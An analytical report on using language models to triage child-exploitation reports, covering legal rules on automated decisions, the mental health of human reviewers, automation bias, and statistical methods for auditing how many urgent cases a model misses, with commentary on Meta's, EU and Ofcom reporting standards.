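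The rule on automated decisions can still apply when a person is involved. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A provider whose reviewers approve nearly every model recommendation could face the same argument. To answer it, the provider would need evidence that reviewers read the material themselves and sometimes overrule the model.

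A separate directive bars police from making solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person's legal position, unless a law permits such decisions and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. Police could therefore use a model to rank reports much more easily than to decide whom to treat as a suspect.

The Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. This right covers people whose accounts the platform closed and people whose reports it rejected, so a child whose report a model rejects can insist that a human look at it. The right generally doesn't extend to private messaging services, where much grooming takes place, and it only helps a child who knows about the decision and complains.

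## What changes for the people who review

American search law and the EU's rules on automated decisions both give providers a reason to have a person look at reported material. That person may be a contractor's employee in Asia, a hotline analyst or a police officer, and viewing the material can harm them. Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks AI could take over, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. Whether this protects reviewers depends on which items they no longer have to see, and several tools meant to make the remaining material less distressing have done badly in trials.

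### Distress among moderators and police

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a ten-question measure of psychological distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression. An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found higher rates of 34.6% and 47.6%. That survey recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, so people in distress may have been more likely to answer. The newer survey's 80% response rate makes it more trustworthy, at least for that company. Only 34.4% of its moderators had seen CSAM, while 76.9% had seen hate speech, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of the two.

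Clinical evidence comes mainly from lawsuits. Dr Ian Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at a Nairobi hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. The moderators' lawyers filed the diagnoses in December 2024 in a case against Meta and its contractor (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The material the moderators reviewed showed murders, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work.

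A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire. But Kanyanya examined people in connection with a lawsuit, so his figures can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's illness was due to the job, and Meta's settlement with moderators who accused it of failing to protect them.

Police officers describe similar symptoms. In the interview study *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, seven participants reported flashbacks, some set off by being with children they knew. Two reported no effect.

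### How much of the harm comes from the material

A model could help reviewers simply by reducing how much abuse material they see if the harm rose in proportion to exposure, but surveys give mixed support for that. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly, while those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as the least exposed group. This looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise.

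In *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (2023), Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues surveyed 500 American investigators and forensic examiners, the largest group here that works specifically on child abuse. Their symptoms were not linked to how long they had done the work or how many days a month they viewed the material. Frequent viewing of violent material was weakly linked to post-traumatic stress, with a correlation of 0.09 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Viewing a very high number of videos was similarly weakly linked to depression and anxiety.

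Working conditions mattered more. Investigators with more control over the work they were assigned had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety (a correlation of −0.19), as did those whose agency had a wellness programme (−0.21). Those who learned how their cases ended also had better mental health. In the earlier moderator survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks.

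None of this proves the material is harmless. The people who suffer most may leave their jobs, so the survey misses them. An apparent effect can also be the cause. Investigators who shrank images on their screens had more post-traumatic symptoms, probably because distressed people are more likely to shrink them. Similarly, someone who is already unwell may feel less supported by colleagues.

Following the same people over time would help, but the best attempt has gaps. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators at the contractor TaskUs, which offered them resilience training during paid hours. Secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering, stayed flat at about 21 on a scale of 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly. The study had no comparison group without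 the training, and the researchers worked for TaskUs. Only 131 of the 311 moderators had data at the last stage, so we don't know how the other 180 were doing by then.

### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan had Google reviewers work with unaltered images for two weeks, then with greyscale or blurred images for two weeks. Positive mood rose among the 76 who saw greyscale images and fell among the 37 who saw blurred ones, who found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative mood.

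Everyone in that trial had seen the ordinary images first, so some may have expected the altered ones to be easier. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 309 people to see normal, blurred or greyscale versions of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, which also had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images in the next few minutes.

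In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. Those who picked blur or greyscale became almost as anxious as the rest (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Their negative mood rose slightly less (0.18 standard deviations), but that could easily be chance. They found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose the altered images. Most of them still believed the alteration had reduced the impact, so a provider shouldn't judge such a tool by asking reviewers whether they like it.

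In Lewitzka and colleagues' study, participants who saw blurred images put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. The Internet Watch Foundation trains its analysts not to "fill in the gaps" when they view abuse, and blurred images may lead them to do so. Few of the participants had worked as moderators, and none saw child abuse images, so professionals might respond differently. Letting reviewers adjust the blur on each image may work better. In an earlier experiment that Lewitzka and colleagues discuss, people who could adjust the blur with a slider ended the task in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images.

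Results for video are more encouraging. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques and found that two, giving the video a cartoon look and mixing in pleasant videos, significantly reduced negative emotions. But *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested breaks with cute or awe-inspiring pictures on more than 300 experienced moderators and found little benefit.

For text, a language model can rewrite the worst passages. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had 80 people judge 100 online comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the originals, and the others saw versions that hid the target of the abuse, softened the wording, or did both and let the reader click to reveal the original. Mood and fatigue worsened by about the same amount in every group, although 75% of those who read softened wording felt that it protected them. With only 20 people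 in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

People also rated the softened comments as less severe, with averages between 3.56 and 3.66, compared with 3.94 for the originals. Those who read the softened wording took 26 minutes instead of 18. They caught slightly more of the hateful comments, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In child safety, a reviewer who reads a softened version of a threat may underrate its severity and put the report in the wrong queue.

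### Summaries, duplicates and time limits

A model could instead describe an image or video in words, so that the reviewer doesn't have to look at it. *UNIVID* (2026) presents a model that writes captions for videos, which human auditors can read as evidence that a video breaks the rules. The researchers designed it to make decisions easier to explain and systems easier to maintain, and did not test whether reviewers felt better. No one appears to have published a trial that replaced abuse images with descriptions. Descriptions could also cause distress, since some of the officers who had flashbacks linked the flashbacks to written details of a case.

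Relying on a description also loses the legal advantage of human review, because a moderator who reads only the description hasn't viewed the file. The officer who eventually opens the file still has to see the material. Descriptions may still be useful for ranking reports or dismissing obvious mistakes, with a person opening only the files that the provider intends to report.

Removing duplicates has a clearer benefit, because reviewers can't be harmed by copies of an image they never see. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical items as one of the main ways to make human review more efficient, along with software that finds the relevant moment in a video so reviewers don't have to watch it all. Hash matching already does much of this grouping for files. A language model could group blackmail messages that follow the same script, so a reviewer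 could read one in full and check the others for details that differ, such as a deadline.

Limits on viewing time are common advice with little evidence behind them. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, recommends that analysts review material for no more than four hours a day. Only 21 of the 500 investigators in Mitchell and colleagues' survey worked under time limits or rotations. Their symptoms were no better than those of the other investigators, but 21 people are too few to show whether these measures help.

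Support outside the queue is at least as promising, if people use it. *Practices and Policies Around Wellness* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 62% of respondents from American child-exploitation task forces and their partner agencies said their agency had a wellness programme. The barrier they mentioned most was the stigma of asking for help. In Spence and DeMarco's study, moderators who worried about confidentiality had markedly higher distress. A provider that logs every decision for its model should keep those logs separate from the counselling service.

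### A denser queue

Triage can make each shift harder even if the model works well. Of the million reports used earlier to compare thresholds, 2,500 are urgent. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each report reads 96 in an eight-hour day. If she read them in random order, she would see an urgent one about every four days. If the model with 95% recall and 98% specificity chose what she read, she would see about ten a day.

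The model removes harmless reports, such as memes and mistaken complaints, which were dull but gave reviewers a rest. It removes almost none of the urgent reports, which partly overlap with the most distressing ones. As a result, many reviewers could face the daily exposure that Spence and DeMarco linked to higher distress.

A model lightens reviewers' work only if it also takes over some of the severe reports, as Discord's software does with known material. But the New Mexico order requires human review of new material, as the EU's temporary scanning rules did. Reviewers will therefore still see new images, along with conversations that are hard for the model to judge.

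A daily limit on severe items would spread the load but require more working days. The team in the example needs about 233 working days to read everything the model escalates. If nobody could read more than five urgent reports a day, the 2,375 urgent ones alone would take 475. Reviewers would spend more than half of each shift on other work, and the model already does most of the easy work. The provider could fill the time with appeals, training, policy writing or calls to victims, but a company that adopted the model to save money may not want to pay for that time.

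Reviewers may also have to work faster. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to Spence and DeMarco, and a manager who believes the model has already read the grooming chats might expect the same speed for those. In the earlier survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks had more distress and lower wellbeing. A queue ordered entirely by software also leaves reviewers with little control over what comes next. In the police survey, control over the work was among the factors most consistently linked to better health.

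Reviewers may also be blamed for the model's mistakes. In the invented sextortion report, the model placed the suspect in the wrong town and the reviewer deleted the mistake. Had she missed it, the log would have shown that she approved it. Many employers expect moderators to be right more than 95% of the time, and it is unclear how a provider should divide responsibility when a reviewer approves a machine's error after a minute's reading. No one seems to have measured how this affects reviewers. A provider could reduce the strain by recording the model's contribution separately and by telling reviewers how their cases ended. Such feedback costs very little and was associated with better mental health among investigators.

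### Agreeing with the machine

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human studies in which people followed incorrect advice and missed problems that the machine didn't flag. In a triage system, a reviewer might approve a mistaken accusation because the model rated it 9 out of 10, or overlook a planned meeting because it isn't in the model's summary.

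The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised study of 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. This suggests that, in review consoles, rejecting the model's answer should take no more clicks than accepting it. If reviewers can agree with one key but have to write a paragraph to overrule the model, they will probably accept more of its wrong answers.

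Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing familiar work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found it was much weaker. An experienced child-safety analyst may therefore resist a bad suggestion better than these experiments imply, though a tired contractor with 20 seconds for each item might not. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation, cites earlier research in which human moderators also relied too much on algorithmic suggestions.

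Reviewers can also trust the model too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a model that researchers ran on one Reddit forum to report toxic comments. The forum's moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised so many false alarms. In the earlier example's urgent queue, a reviewer who finds nothing in eight flags out of nine could easily start to dismiss the ninth.

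Explanations don't reliably reduce reviewers' over-reliance on the model. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is another reason for the model to cite particular messages, which makes its answer easier to check.

A better-supported remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's recommendation. For the boy's report, the reviewer would read the chat, choose a category and an urgency level, and only then see the model's choices. If they match hers, the report proceeds, and if they differ, she looks again or asks a colleague, and the console saves her first and final answers. The provider then also learns how often reviewers change their answers after seeing the model's, and whether the changes are improvements.

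This procedure takes time, because the reviewer can't start from the model's summary. The reviewer can also still infer the model's opinion from a report's place at the front of the urgent queue, even if the screen doesn't show it. Mixing in some unlabelled ordinary reports would weaken that signal. In an emergency, such as a threat that expires in ten minutes, it makes sense to show the reviewer everything at once and check the judgement afterwards.

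*Conditional Delegation* tests another division of labour, in which moderators write rules for when to trust the model. A team might accept its answer on spam but never on a conversation in which someone mentions an age. Writing the rules lets people decide calmly, before they have a particular case in front of them.

None of these experiments on reliance appears to have used child exploitation reports. A provider could run one on its own closed cases by showing half of its reviewers the model's answer before they judge each case and the other half after, deliberately including some wrong answers.

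### Overlooking rare cases

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had grown used to answering "no" and stopped looking too soon.

The effect was strong in a laboratory task that involved scanning pictures, but it may not carry over to reading chats. If it does, triage should help reviewers of the urgent queue, where about one report in nine is a real case, compared with one in 400 before triage. It would also make checking the closed queue harder. In the same example, the model closes 977,675 reports, of which 125, or about one in 7,800, are urgent. A person could read those reports for months without finding an urgent one, and might then miss the first one that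 appears. Seeding the sample with known cases keeps people alert and shows how many they miss.

### Contracts, unions and skill

Meta's move to language models is already reducing the number of people who do this work. Contract companies are losing it first because Meta is not renewing their contracts, heise online reports, citing the Financial Times. In the spring of 2026, Meta also announced that it would lay off around 10% of its own workforce and move thousands of employees to AI departments. Informants told the newspaper that the change in moderation will save billions of dollars and is mainly meant to help pay for AI investments. Meta denies this and says it aims to improve quality. In its own announcement of the moderation change, Meta promised less reliance on outside vendors and stronger internal teams, and wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment".

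Unions have objected most publicly at TikTok. In July 2025 its moderators in Berlin went on strike with the union ver.di over plans to replace about 150 of them with AI and contractors. A month later, the company put several hundred British jobs at risk. The Communication Workers Union called the AI systems immature and accused TikTok of putting profit before safety. TikTok described the change as a reorganisation that would concentrate the work in fewer places. The unions want to protect their members' jobs and the company wants to cut costs, and neither side has published error rates for child-safety reports that would help an outsider judge their claims.

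Not all moderators want to be rid of the work. Of the people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. IWF analysts take satisfaction in knowing that their assessments help the police. But the Kenyan moderators' symptoms lasted long after the job ended. If a provider drops a contractor because a model can do the work, the contractor's workers may also lose access to counselling, unless the contract requires support to continue.

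The loss of skill could eventually harm children as well. If Meta's most experienced reviewers leave, the company will have no good standard to test new systems against. According to heise online, some insiders already complain that Meta lacks adequate measures of how its models perform.

New experts will also be harder to train. Novices have usually learned on easy reports, with a colleague nearby, before moving to difficult ones. When a model closes the easy reports, novices start with blackmail and ambiguous grooming chats, and read them with the model's interpretation already on the screen. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood the work well but learned the least from it.

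No published study seems to track what happens to child-safety reviewers' skill after a model takes over first-line review. In the meantime, a provider could have people judge a sample of all incoming reports, perhaps one in twenty, without the model's help. That would give novices ordinary cases to learn from and experienced reviewers regular practice. It would take a lot of staff time at a large company, since 5% of a million reports is 50,000, more than twice as many as the model in the example escalates. Even 1% would add 10,000 reports, or about 830 hours of reading.

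## How reliability can be audited

Auditors can estimate how often the model is wrong by comparing its judgments with those people make without its help. Missed cases are hard to find because they are among the reports the model closed. To estimate recall, the share of real cases the model catches, an auditor has to read closed reports, nearly all of which are harmless.

### Sampling the closed queue

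Auditors read a random sample, because reading the whole queue would defeat the purpose of triage. Software should draw the sample, because people choosing reports may unintentionally avoid awkward ones. It should draw from everything the system closed, including reports that a filter dropped before the language model read them.

Suppose the sample contains no missed cases. The queue may still have some, but the clean sample limits how many there can plausibly be. If a share *p* of the closed reports are missed cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reports include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible miss rate is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

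(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a queue of about 900,000 reports, the number that the loose setting closed out of a million in the earlier comparison of thresholds.

| Closed reports read, with no missed case | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed cases this still allows | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
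|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 2,700 | 83 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 270 | 833 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 2,500 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 27 | 8,333 hours |

If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of 1,000 reports, the number missed overall could still be higher than the 2,500 urgent reports assumed in the whole million. Even if they find none in 30,000, as many as 90 could have been missed. Reading those 30,000 reports would take 2,500 hours, compared with 1,860 hours to review everything escalated at the middle setting.

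The upper limit on missed cases also gives a lower limit on recall. The loose setting finds 2,475 urgent reports, so if it misses at most 90, its recall is at least 96.5%. Its true recall in the example is 99%, with 25 missed cases, but an audit of this size couldn't confirm that. A random sample of 30,000 reports would include at least one of the 25 about 57% of the time. One missed case in the sample raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which allows up to 142 missed cases in the queue.

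A provider can spread the audit over a year, at about 82 reports a day, which would keep one person busy. But the result would then be an average over every model and policy the provider used that year, which could hide a month of poor performance.

### Auditors who overlook cases

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognise every missed case in the sample. That is unlikely when real cases are this rare, as the experiment with tools in cluttered pictures suggests. If auditors catch 80% of the missed cases they read, 30,000 readings count as only 24,000. The upper limit then rises from one missed case in 10,000 closed reports to one in 8,000, or about 110 among 900,000. The auditors would have to read 37,500 reports without finding a missed case to bring the limit back to one in 10,000.

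A provider can estimate the auditors' catch rate by adding known cases to the sample they review. If the auditors catch 80 of 100 known cases, their true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. This estimate is probably too high, because someone has already identified the known cases as real. The cases the model misses also tend to be vague or polite, and people overlook those more easily too.

Auditors also make the opposite mistake of calling harmless reports urgent. If they do this with one harmless report in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 would yield about 30 false misses, compared with about four real ones at the middle setting. A second person should confirm every miss before it enters the calculation.

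### Reading more where misses are likely

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the closed queue into groups and reads a larger share of some than of others. The obvious grouping is by the model's score. Suppose the middle setting closes 977,675 reports and misses 125 urgent ones, 100 of them among the 50,000 reports that scored just below the threshold. The auditor reads 10,000 reports from that group and 10,000 from the rest.

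The auditor should find about 20 missed cases in the group near the threshold, compared with two or three in a simple random sample of 20,000, which gives the provider many more examples to learn from. Because the auditor read a fifth of the group, each missed case found represents five in the queue, so the estimate for the group is 100.

The other 927,675 reports contain 25 missed cases, and an auditor who reads a sample of 10,000 will usually find none. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with up to 278 missed cases. About a quarter of the time the sample will include one or more, and each adds 93 to the estimate. Stratifying therefore works well for cases the model was unsure about and poorly for those it confidently dismissed, such as a chat with planted text or unfamiliar slang. An auditor who samples only near the threshold will never see the confidently dismissed cases.

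### What the audit costs readers and users

Auditors who randomly sample the closed queue see little severe material, because the model has already removed most of it. In 30,000 reports closed by the middle setting, they would see about four urgent cases. If the provider deliberately seeded the sample with one known case per 100 reports, they would also see 300 real cases of abuse or blackmail, which would cause most of their distress. Using written reports as seeds and rotating the auditors would reduce the harm. With too few seeds, though, auditors may stop looking carefully.

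The audit also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who reports a message has invited a person to read it, but the other people in the conversation have not. The intrusion is greater when the closed queue consists of unreported private messages that software scanned, because nobody asked for those to be read.

### Agreement between reviewers

An audit relies on the accuracy of the judgements it treats as correct. Having two people judge the same reports separately shows how much those judgements depend on who makes them. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when real cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each call 50 of 1,000 reports urgent, but only 30 of these are the same. They agree on 960 reports, or 96%, but on fewer than half of the 70 that at least one of them called urgent.

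Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each picked 5% of reports at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Observed agreement of 96% therefore gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that moderate. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which people also reached only moderate agreement about harm in implicitly toxic statements, and much grooming is similarly implicit.

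A published statistic can change because reviewers work differently, even if users behave the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.09% to 0.11% of what people viewed on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

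High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, as the San Francisco father's case showed.

### Known cases and parallel review

Auditors can also send seeded test cases through the whole system, from the report button to the reviewer's screen. This tests parts that a sample of finished decisions would miss, such as the software that fetches the conversation and the rules that route the report. If Meta and NCMEC had sent agreed test reports through their new lower-priority category, they would probably have found the coding error that sent real reports to police task forces. Seeded cases cannot reveal a kind of abuse that nobody thought to include.

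In parallel running, people and the model judge the same incoming reports without seeing each other's answers. This is safer for children because the human decisions still stand. The drawback is again that urgent reports are rare. A trial with 10,000 random reports contains about 25 urgent ones, and if the model finds 24 of them, its true recall could be between about 80% and 99%.

Parallel running can also help estimate how many urgent cases people and the model both missed. Suppose that in 100,000 reports, people find 200 urgent cases, the model finds 225, and 180 are on both lists. The model found 90% of the cases that people found. If it also found 90% of all urgent cases, the total is 225 / 0.9, or 250. The two lists together contain 245, so about five are on neither list.

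Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing fish. It assumes that the two sides make independent mistakes. If both tend to overlook patient, polite grooming, the real number is higher than five, and the method cannot detect the error.

### Languages, age groups and new versions

Checking recall separately for each language multiplies the work. To show a miss rate below one in 10,000 in each of 20 languages, people would have to read 600,000 closed reports and find no missed cases. For a language with only a few thousand closed reports a year, it may be simpler to read them all, provided the company employs someone who speaks it. Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but this means only that the systems will produce an answer in those languages, not that the answer will be correct.

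Results broken down by age group can mislead, because a provider often knows a child's age only from the child's own claim or a software estimate. If the model closed a report because it mistook a 14-year-old for an adult, the audit may count the error under adults, which would make the model look more reliable for 14-year-olds than it is. Auditors should estimate the child's age from the conversation and record it before they see the age on file.

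The system needs a retest after every change of model, prompt or policy. Reading only the reports on which the old and new versions disagree takes far less time than a full audit and shows whether recall went up or down. This comparison doesn't show the level of recall, because nobody reads the reports that both versions close. If people always label the same reports, the team will gradually tune the system to them, so each retest needs some fresh ones.

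### What the police learn later

Police sometimes find out what a report was really about, for example when they search a suspect's phone. A provider that received these findings could compare them with the model's urgency score. Without them, it can only compare the model's judgement with another reader's.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which renews the exemption for scanning private messages, notes in its preamble that providers may ask police to acknowledge receipt of a report. An acknowledgement doesn't show whether the report was right. Case outcomes would take months or years to arrive, and a case that police drop for lack of staff should not be counted as a false alarm.

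When police catch an offender by some other route, the provider can check what the model did with earlier reports about the account. This is the only method described here that finds cases that looked harmless to every reader, but it depends on old records. Under the preamble to the EU exemption, providers should delete data from scanned messages immediately once they no longer strictly need it, including when the scan identified no suspected abuse. A provider could argue that it needs a small sample for checking accuracy. Without one, auditors would have to read items as the system closes them.

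### Meta's published error rates

Meta reported in March that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. The figure is so small mainly because the total includes every ordinary post, and it gives neither precision nor recall. Meta's statement would still be true if users had posted 200 billion items and Meta had removed 150 million of them, all by mistake, since that is 0.075% of the total. It would also be true if Meta had removed nothing.

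The same page mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" of the quarter, but Meta doesn't specify how long the period was or which rules the bug affected. In the previous quarter, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. At a similar rate, each day of the bug would have added at least another 570,000, and the headline figure would still have been under 0.1%.

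Meta does publish its precision elsewhere. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta's method for measuring precision is reasonable. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of content that Meta has acted on, and the company calculates a 95% range. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's worked example gets the meaning backwards, presumably by accident, and describes 98% precision as 9,800 mistakes in 10,000. Meta acknowledges that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement.

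These figures combine removals under every rule, from spam to terrorism. The false positive counts and precision figures together imply roughly 490 million removals in the third quarter of 2025. In the following quarter, Meta acted on 9.9 million items for child sexual exploitation, about 2% of that number. If precision for child exploitation dropped from 90% to 40%, the combined figure would therefore fall by only about one percentage point.

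Meta also says its CyberTips about inappropriate interactions with children rose from more than 486,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to more than 660,000 in the fourth. Without precision or recall for these reports, nobody outside Meta can tell whether it found more grooming or raised more false alarms.

Meta's closest published measure of missed content is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to material that breaks its rules. Meta is beginning to use AI to help measure it. If similar models both remove content and label the sample used to estimate prevalence, they will tend to miss the same items, and prevalence will look lower than it is. People should label at least part of the sample without AI help.

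A useful report would cover child exploitation separately and include an audit of the closed queue. With the middle setting, it might look like this.

| Measure, child exploitation reports only | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated to a person | 22,325 |
| Urgent among those escalated | 2,375 (precision 11%) |
| Closed by the model | 977,675 |
| Closed reports read by auditors | 30,000 |
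| Missed cases they found | 3 |
| Seeded cases they caught | 80 of 100 |
| Estimated missed cases | 122 (upper limit 316) |
| Estimated recall | 95% (lower limit 88%) |

The estimates allow for the auditors' 80% catch rate. The report should also give waiting times, the dates on which the model or policy changed, and the length and effect of any bug. Publishing recall for each language would show offenders where detection is weakest, so a provider could instead give those figures to a regulator in confidence.

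### Error rates in EU transparency reports

The EU's exemption for scanning private messages lapsed on April 3, 2026, and the Council adopted a renewed version in July, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The new version runs until April 3, 2028. Negotiators are still working on a permanent law and are due to meet on December 8, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

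Under the renewed exemption, a provider must publish a report within six months after the rules enter into force and then by January 31 each year. The preamble lists what the report should cover, including the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" for each technology and the measures taken to limit them. The first reports are due in early 2027.

This is better than a single figure for a whole company, because a provider with a hash matcher and a grooming classifier would have to give an error rate for each. But the preamble mentions only false positives, so a provider could dismiss nearly everything and report a very low error rate. It also doesn't specify what to divide the errors by. A system that scans a billion messages and flags 11,000, 10,000 of them wrongly, can report an error rate of 0.001%, although 91% of its flags were wrong.

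Such reports have not always been easy to obtain. For *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"*, Andre Meister asked the European Commission for copies of the reports made under the earlier exemption. He was still waiting after 45 working days, but eventually received several, including those from Meta, Google, LinkedIn and Yubo.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) makes providers use a common machine-readable format, which helps researchers compare companies, but the error rates still aren't comparable if one company measures its errors by sampling and another by counting successful appeals.

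### Ofcom's accuracy standards

The British system examines how a developer tested its tool. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a service to use a detection tool that it has accredited, or to try to develop or find one that meets the same standards. The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) covers four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Assessors give each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 otherwise. The first three principles each count for 30% of the overall score, and maintainability counts for 10%.

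The pass mark for performance metrics, 80 out of 100, is demanding. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) lists five sample questions under that heading, worth 25 points, so a tool would need full marks on four of them. Full marks on the first require independent verification and breakdowns of false positives by language and type of content.

Missed cases get less attention, since the false negative rate comes last in a list of metrics that Ofcom doesn't require. A tool could in principle score zero on the question about overall performance and still reach 80 with full marks on the other four. Ofcom describes the questions as illustrative and may well change them.

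Ofcom prefers studies that last more than a year and gives those under six months one point, but a provider that changes its language model every few months will never have a year of data on one version. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, includes an option to tie accreditation to a specific version for a fixed period, perhaps four years. A service under an order might then have to keep running an old model while a better one waited for approval.

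Ofcom doesn't make developers test on a common dataset because it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had tested honestly or had processed the data to improve their results (*Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7*, 2026). This is a good argument for having someone else run the test. Ofcom's consultants put the first-year cost of a scheme with independent testing at £1.2 million to £9.3 million, against £233,000 to £1.8 million for an audit of documents alone. After that, the difference would be less than £1 million a year. That seems affordable for a national scheme, so lawful access to abuse images is probably the greater obstacle.

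Ofcom's accreditation scheme is not yet running. Griffiths (2026) wrote to the government for Ofcom in June, listing accreditation among the functions that Ofcom was still setting up and asking for more resources. The consultants expected the design to take six to 14 months and each accreditation another four to nine, so the first accredited tool is unlikely before 2027. The standards apply to tools that identify illegal content, so a model that only ranks reports from users would probably fall outside them, even though its ranking determines which children's reports a person sees.

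### Auditors who need not hold the files

Most outside auditors can't lawfully possess abuse images, and in the United States they can't deliberately view them either. They can still draw the random sample, choose where to place the seeded test reports and calculate the results, while the provider's own reviewers look at the material. This lets auditors catch a team that skips reports or changes labels afterwards, but not an error that all the reviewers share.

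NCMEC can lawfully view the images and already judges the reports it receives, so it is well placed to measure each provider's precision. It never sees the reports that providers close, but it could check a sample of them if Congress allowed providers to send it. Because an appeals court has treated NCMEC as part of the government, a defendant might argue that such an audit was a government search. NCMEC also takes money from Meta, so it would need to use the same method for every provider and publish all the results.

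Police laboratories have conversations with known outcomes, which NCMEC usually lacks. A laboratory could run a provider's model on chats from seized phones and release only the scores. The scores would measure how well the model recognises offenders whom police have already caught, but a different model might do better on those who haven't been caught. Laboratories are also short of time, and few have engineers to spare.

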